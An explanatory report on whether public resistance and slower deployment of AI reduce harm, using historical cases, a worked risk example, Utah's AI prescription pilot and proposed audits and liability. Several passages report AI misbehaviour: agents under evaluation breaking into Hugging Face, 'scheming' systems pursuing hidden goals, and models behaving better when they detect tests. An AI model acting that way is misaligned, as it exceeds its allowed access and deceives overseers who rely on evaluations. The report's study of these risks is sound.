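If Europe had an 80% chance of halting new crops with protests and a 40% chance without them, protests raised the chance by 40 percentage points. The table gives some of the estimates, in percentage points.

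| Outcome | Influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of Harvard's experiment on dimming sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Ronald Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| National bans in the 1970s on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |

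The researcher first calculated protest's influence by subtracting the chance of success without protest from 100%, which assumed that protest had made success certain. A reader pointed out that this exaggerated protest's influence, and the researcher changed the definition. Most of the cases are based on a few hours of reading each. The work on GM crops took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians, so that estimate is better informed, but it is still a personal judgement about what would have happened in Europe without protests.

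Korzekwa instead asks how societies resist technologies that would be worth a great deal of money. Besides nuclear power, the AI Impacts project covered geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate, such as dimming sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have their own reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good.

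Two of these cases suggest that resistance can work against safety. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has stopped even small experiments that could help show whether it is.

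Korzekwa's main doubt about comparing nuclear power with AI concerns who gains. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no single company stood to capture all of that value. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they will presumably fight harder for it.

### Why AI may not follow these examples

All of these studies start from technologies that somebody managed to restrain. If protesters had opposed a hundred technologies and seriously delayed ten, a historian who wrote about six of the ten would make protest look almost unbeatable. Historians can also miss successful resistance, because a technology that opponents stopped early may have left few records, or may now look as if it would have failed anyway. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that met resistance, so these cases can show that resistance sometimes works but not how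 often.

GM crops were also easy for the public to give up, because they gave farmers better control of weeds and insects but offered shoppers almost nothing. Many people already use AI, so they would have more to lose. This difference matters most for proposals to restrict current products, since a halt to future models would not take away the chatbots people already have.

No government thought that forgoing genetically modified maize would make it lose a war, but many officials in Washington and Beijing think that falling behind in AI would be dangerous. Public opposition may still help stop a technology with military value. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 1968 after public opinion and much of the governing party had turned against the bomb. But Swedish leaders had also come to doubt that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and they wanted the money for the welfare state.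 For opposition to AI to have a similar effect in the United States, the president would also have to be persuaded that AI was poor value.

Protesters could find a maize field or a cooling tower, and inspectors could see what it was. A data centre is just as visible, but Korzekwa points out that one training a new AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Software is also easy to copy, a problem that opponents of the Shoreham reactor did not face.

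The most serious difference between nuclear power and AI is how much restraint may be needed. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste they produce, but Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as effective as that on nuclear power, which still left hundreds of reactors running, would not be enough.

### When resistance worked, and when the time was useful

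Resistance caused long delays when a project needed the consent of someone opponents could pressure. Threshing machines needed farmers willing to risk having their haystacks burned, a nuclear plant needed a county to help plan an evacuation, and genetically modified crops needed a group of European governments to vote for them. Resistance was also more effective when the people giving up the technology had a tolerable alternative. Southern English farmers could hire cheap labourers to thresh by hand, Germany had coal, and European farmers had ordinary seed. Northern English farmers kept using threshing machines because labour there was expensive, and France continued with nuclear power because it had little coal or oil.

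A delay made people safer only if somebody used it to find or fix a hazard. That required permission to experiment and an obligation to act on the results, neither of which depends on how dangerous the technology is. Britain allowed experiments on split fields, which a complete ban on planting would have prevented. American utilities were obliged to act on what was learned after Three Mile Island, but the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had no such obligation in 2008.

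Even then, the gain could be lost if the substitute was more harmful. Ordinary maize did Europeans no great harm while they waited for genetically modified varieties. But the coal Germany burned in place of nuclear power did harm people, and improvements in reactor safety could not offset that harm once the reactors had closed.

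## Does slower deployment give more time to make AI safe?

Slower deployment gives people more time to find and fix an AI system's faults, but it makes the system safer only if they use that time well. It also does little about harm that arises inside the company building the system. Demands for particular safeguards, such as outside audits, are more likely to reduce harm than general opposition to AI.

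### The case for delay

People learn about a technology's dangers by using it, and mistakes do less harm while few people depend on it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. If a few hospitals try such a tool first, their doctors can discover the fault before thousands of others trust it.

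Slow adoption also gives institutions time to adapt. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give regulators time to write standards and courts time to settle who pays for accidents. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a robot that stole supplies because its owner wanted them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory.

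Deployment already lags behind capability in some fields. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. But AI that matches doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to deploy, because it needs regulatory approval, changes to hospital routines and staff training. Experts disagree about whether such lags will last.

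Many AI researchers expect a long lag between machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Rewording such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, much less than the 69-year gap. But some leaders of AI companies expect AI to match people at most economically valuable work within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if these leaders are right, institutions would have to prepare far faster or would be too late.

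Public resistance is not necessarily the best way to slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread, for instance by training workers and clarifying the law. They note that use of small drones grew rapidly after American regulators set clear rules in 2016. Their argument supports gradual deployment that people learn from, which a ban would prevent.

### Could a moral backlash slow development?

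Some people hope public hostility will slow AI development as well as deployment. In 2023, an evolutionary psychologist argued that moral stigma could do this faster than formal regulation. If people came to see AI research as evil, talented researchers would move to other fields, investors would avoid AI companies as some avoid tobacco companies, and chipmakers and law firms would refuse their business. Governments would then find it easier to pass strict laws, as they did after people came to see chemical weapons and human cloning as immoral.

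AI work has not acquired this stigma so far. Americans have remained worried about AI since 2023, yet the largest technology companies still planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. People can worry about a product without refusing to rent a flat to the person who makes it. AI also promises profits to far more companies than human cloning did. A disaster could still create the stigma, which would then affect work inside the companies, whereas a boycott of their products might not.

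### What six extra months could achieve

The gain in safety can be much smaller than the delay. In an invented example, a developer has a new model in month 0 that would come into wide use in month 12. Resistance delays this to month 18, so the testing window grows by half.

Suppose the model poses 100 points of risk before anyone tests it, 40 from the developer's own use and 60 from wide use. The developer's own use begins immediately whatever the public does, so delaying wide use can affect at most 60% of the risk.

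Suppose also that each month of new testing lets engineers remove two points of the risk from wide use. Every six months, a newer model replaces the one they have been testing, and they spend two months repeating old tests on it. They get 10 months of new testing if wide use comes in month 12, after one replacement, and 14 months if it comes in month 18, after two.

*remaining risk = 40 + 60 − (2 × months of new testing)*

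| | Wide use in month 12 | Wide use in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Months of new testing | 10 | 14 |
| Points of risk removed | 20 | 28 |
| Points of risk remaining | 80 | 72 |

The six-month delay lengthens the window by 50% but lowers the risk by only 10%, to 72 points. If no newer model arrived, the risk would fall by 16%, from 76 points to 64. If nobody tested anything in the extra six months, it wouldn't fall at all. The developer could also reach 72 points without a delay by hiring enough testers to speed up testing by 40%.

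Nobody has measured the real values, and they surely differ between systems. The example also leaves out the falling cost of AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every six months, so a system delayed by six months may spread faster once released. The delay would then shorten the early period when few people use the system and mistakes do little harm. Limiting the number of users would preserve that period better than delaying the launch.

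### Harm before release

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, so they worry less about the speed of development. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which shows that harm can arise before release. One incident isn't enough to estimate what share of the risk arises this way.

Outsiders usually learn little about AI at this stage. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where drug companies must send the American regulator detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, so the regulator can object before a drug goes on sale.

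Developers also use their systems to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites OpenAI's goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had met the first goal. If this makes new models arrive faster, testers will have to repeat their tests more often. In the example above, a new model every three months would leave six months of new testing in the shorter window and eight in the longer one. The six-month delay would then reduce the risk by only about 5%.

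A delay in public release could still give researchers time to study dangerous behaviour. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Researchers might discover such a system before millions of people rely on it. But if the developer's engineers keep using it during the delay, it could do damage inside the company.

Resistance can affect this internal risk if it cuts off the money, chips or staff that developers need, as opposition to data centres might eventually do. A more direct approach would be to require an outside check before a company uses a powerful new system internally. Several developers' safety policies already commit them to testing whether their systems can greatly speed up AI research. A law could require an outside check of any system that reaches that threshold.

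### Use that moves or goes unreported

When an organisation is slow to adopt AI, its staff may use it anyway. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. These organisations adopt AI cautiously because a failure could cut off essential services. Yet 26 of the 27 reported "shadow AI", or AI use that the organisation had not approved. One interviewee estimated that 80% or 90% of people were doing it. The one organisation that had not seen any had blocked unapproved tools early.

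Shadow AI is harder to make safe, because after a mistake there may be no record of what the employee asked or what the AI answered. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents. Staff mostly used public chatbots, and nobody reported using AI agents or using AI for safety-critical tasks. Official caution may therefore have kept AI from controlling pumps and power lines, even though it didn't stop staff from using chatbots. This is only moderately reassuring, because senior staff may not know everything that happens on the front line.

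Use can also move to another country or another model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Companies can't take some of these models back, because anyone can download and run them. Withholding a dangerous model would therefore gain only months. Kapoor and Narayanan still see some value in testing models before release, because it could give defenders those months to prepare.

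### What people learn only from use

Some faults don't show up in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in a test than with customers.

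Effects on society are even harder to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast in 2021 how AI would develop up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has acknowledged that those about its social effects were mostly wrong. Another year of study before release may therefore not reveal these effects, even to people who understand the technology well.

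The need for real-world testing is a good argument against keeping a system out of use entirely, but a weaker one against releasing it slowly. Waymo's small, closely watched services suggest that testers often need some real use but rarely need millions of users to find the most common faults.

### Time that nobody uses

A delay is wasted if nobody has the staff or money to act on what testers find. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review of the results by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's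 maintainers.

By that count, only about 4% had been fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the list. Even so, AI found flaws much faster than people repaired them. More time would help the maintainers, but adding more maintainers would also help.

Kapoor and Narayanan give a political reason why governments may delay AI without preparing for it. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires funding from Congress and cooperation between many agencies. A government may therefore take credit for a delay while hospitals remain as easy to attack as before.

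One remedy is to end a delay when enough progress has been made rather than on a fixed date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. A government could apply this to deployment by allowing wider use of a hacking tool once hospitals have fixed their most serious security flaws. It would also need to set a deadline for the repairs, or the hospitals could delay a useful tool indefinitely.

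### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying this kind of approach with AI that prescribes medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes Nolla Health's pilot, in which an AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

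The checks on the AI loosen as the number of patients grows, regardless of how much time has passed. If few people sign up, the AI stays under strict review for longer. A six-month moratorium, by contrast, would end after six months even if nobody had learned anything.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some of the state's rules for the company Nolla for 12 months from the day its service opens, and leaves the others in force. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement doesn't waive, and the state says it is not endorsing the technology. Utah has therefore used conditions to make a deployment possible.

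Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. When reviewers find no serious errors, statisticians use a simple rule to estimate how high the true rate could still be, with 95% confidence:

*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients*

If doctors review 500 patients and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for heart drugs if an error could kill. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 patients without finding a serious error. A state that copied the pilot for more dangerous medicines should therefore make the early stages much longer.

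The pilot began in October 2026, so it is too early to say whether the reviews catch mistakes. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other AI pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. There is no evidence that public pressure produced any of these conditions, although most Americans are uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment.

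### Visible uses and dangerous ones

People mostly resist the AI they can see, such as a taxi on their street or a chatbot in their child's classroom. Criminals and terrorists don't need permission to use AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt it. A bank may take two years to approve an AI system that detects fraud, while a fraudster can start using AI immediately. If public unease makes the bank take three years, its customers may be less safe.

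The moral backlash described above might have the same problem. Its most likely triggers include job losses and sexual chatbots, which come from products already on sale, so angry people might get those products banned without restricting the development of more dangerous systems.

How serious this objection is depends on which dangers matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative. They think job losses, discrimination and mass surveillance deserve more attention if AI develops like earlier technologies. People can see some of these harms for themselves, so on this view they are often resisting the right things. Someone who mainly fears AI escaping human control would find the same resistance nearly useless.

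### Do careful developers lose ground?

A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to managing AI's risks. Public pressure can make the problem worse if it mostly affects companies that care about their reputation.

Driverless cars are the best evidence that caution can help a company succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo expanded cautiously and outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber, and they believe its caution helped. But people can usually tell which car caused a crash, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to one company's design. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on algorithms that recommend posts, and regulators were slow to respond.

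Some harms from chatbots and AI agents will probably be easy to trace, and others will be hard to trace. When a harm is hard to trace, careful companies need a rule that binds their competitors too. A national law can bind competitors within one country, but developers abroad may still gain an advantage.

### Blunt opposition and specific demands

People uneasy about AI can oppose it altogether or make specific demands. The table compares general opposition with three such demands.

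| Demand | Effect on timing | Does it cover internal use? | Attitude that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow AI | Delay, with no work required | Only if it slows development too | AI is moving too fast |
| Testing before release | Delay for as long as the tests take | Only if the tests come before internal use | Safety matters more than speed |
| Outside audits | Usually little | Yes, if auditors have access | Companies can't be trusted to check themselves |
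| Liability | None directly | Yes, if someone is harmed and can sue | Companies should pay for the harm they cause |

Blanket opposition to AI is easy to understand, and most Americans already say AI is moving too fast. It can frighten companies into accepting safeguards they would otherwise refuse. But it delays useful systems along with dangerous ones, and a company can satisfy it by waiting, without making its systems safer.

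When a release is delayed for testing, the extra time at least goes toward checking whether the system is safe. Americans seem willing to accept the delay, since most told Gallup they wanted safety rules even if development slowed down. The tests have to be good, though, and a company under pressure to launch has a reason to choose easy ones.

Outside audits suit Americans, who distrust both companies and government and support independent safety standards by a large majority. An auditor could also examine internal systems, which customers never see. The audits that six companies promised under the White House accord will help only if the auditors can see those systems and someone is required to act on what they find.

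Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without specifying how or when they must act. Bengio and colleagues warn that harm from AI is often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that blame is often hard to divide among the developer, the company that built the product and the user. Liability can still apply before release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Anger at a particular company probably does more to support such lawsuits than a general fear of AI.

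Fear of losing jobs, one of the most widespread worries about AI, doesn't lead naturally to any of the three specific demands. A system that passes every test and audit may replace a clerk sooner, because her employer can rely on it. People worried about job losses have more reason to ask for a ban, or for a contract like the dockworkers', than for better testing.

The last of the three links between public unease and reduced harm, from slower deployment to safer AI, is therefore the weakest. People sometimes act on their unease, and they have helped keep driverless taxis out of some cities and data centres out of some towns. There are far fewer cases in which anyone used the delay to make AI safer, partly because most of the people resisting wanted something else. Specific demands strengthen this last link, but they may weaken the first, because it is harder to get people to a council meeting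 to demand an audit than to demand that a project stop.
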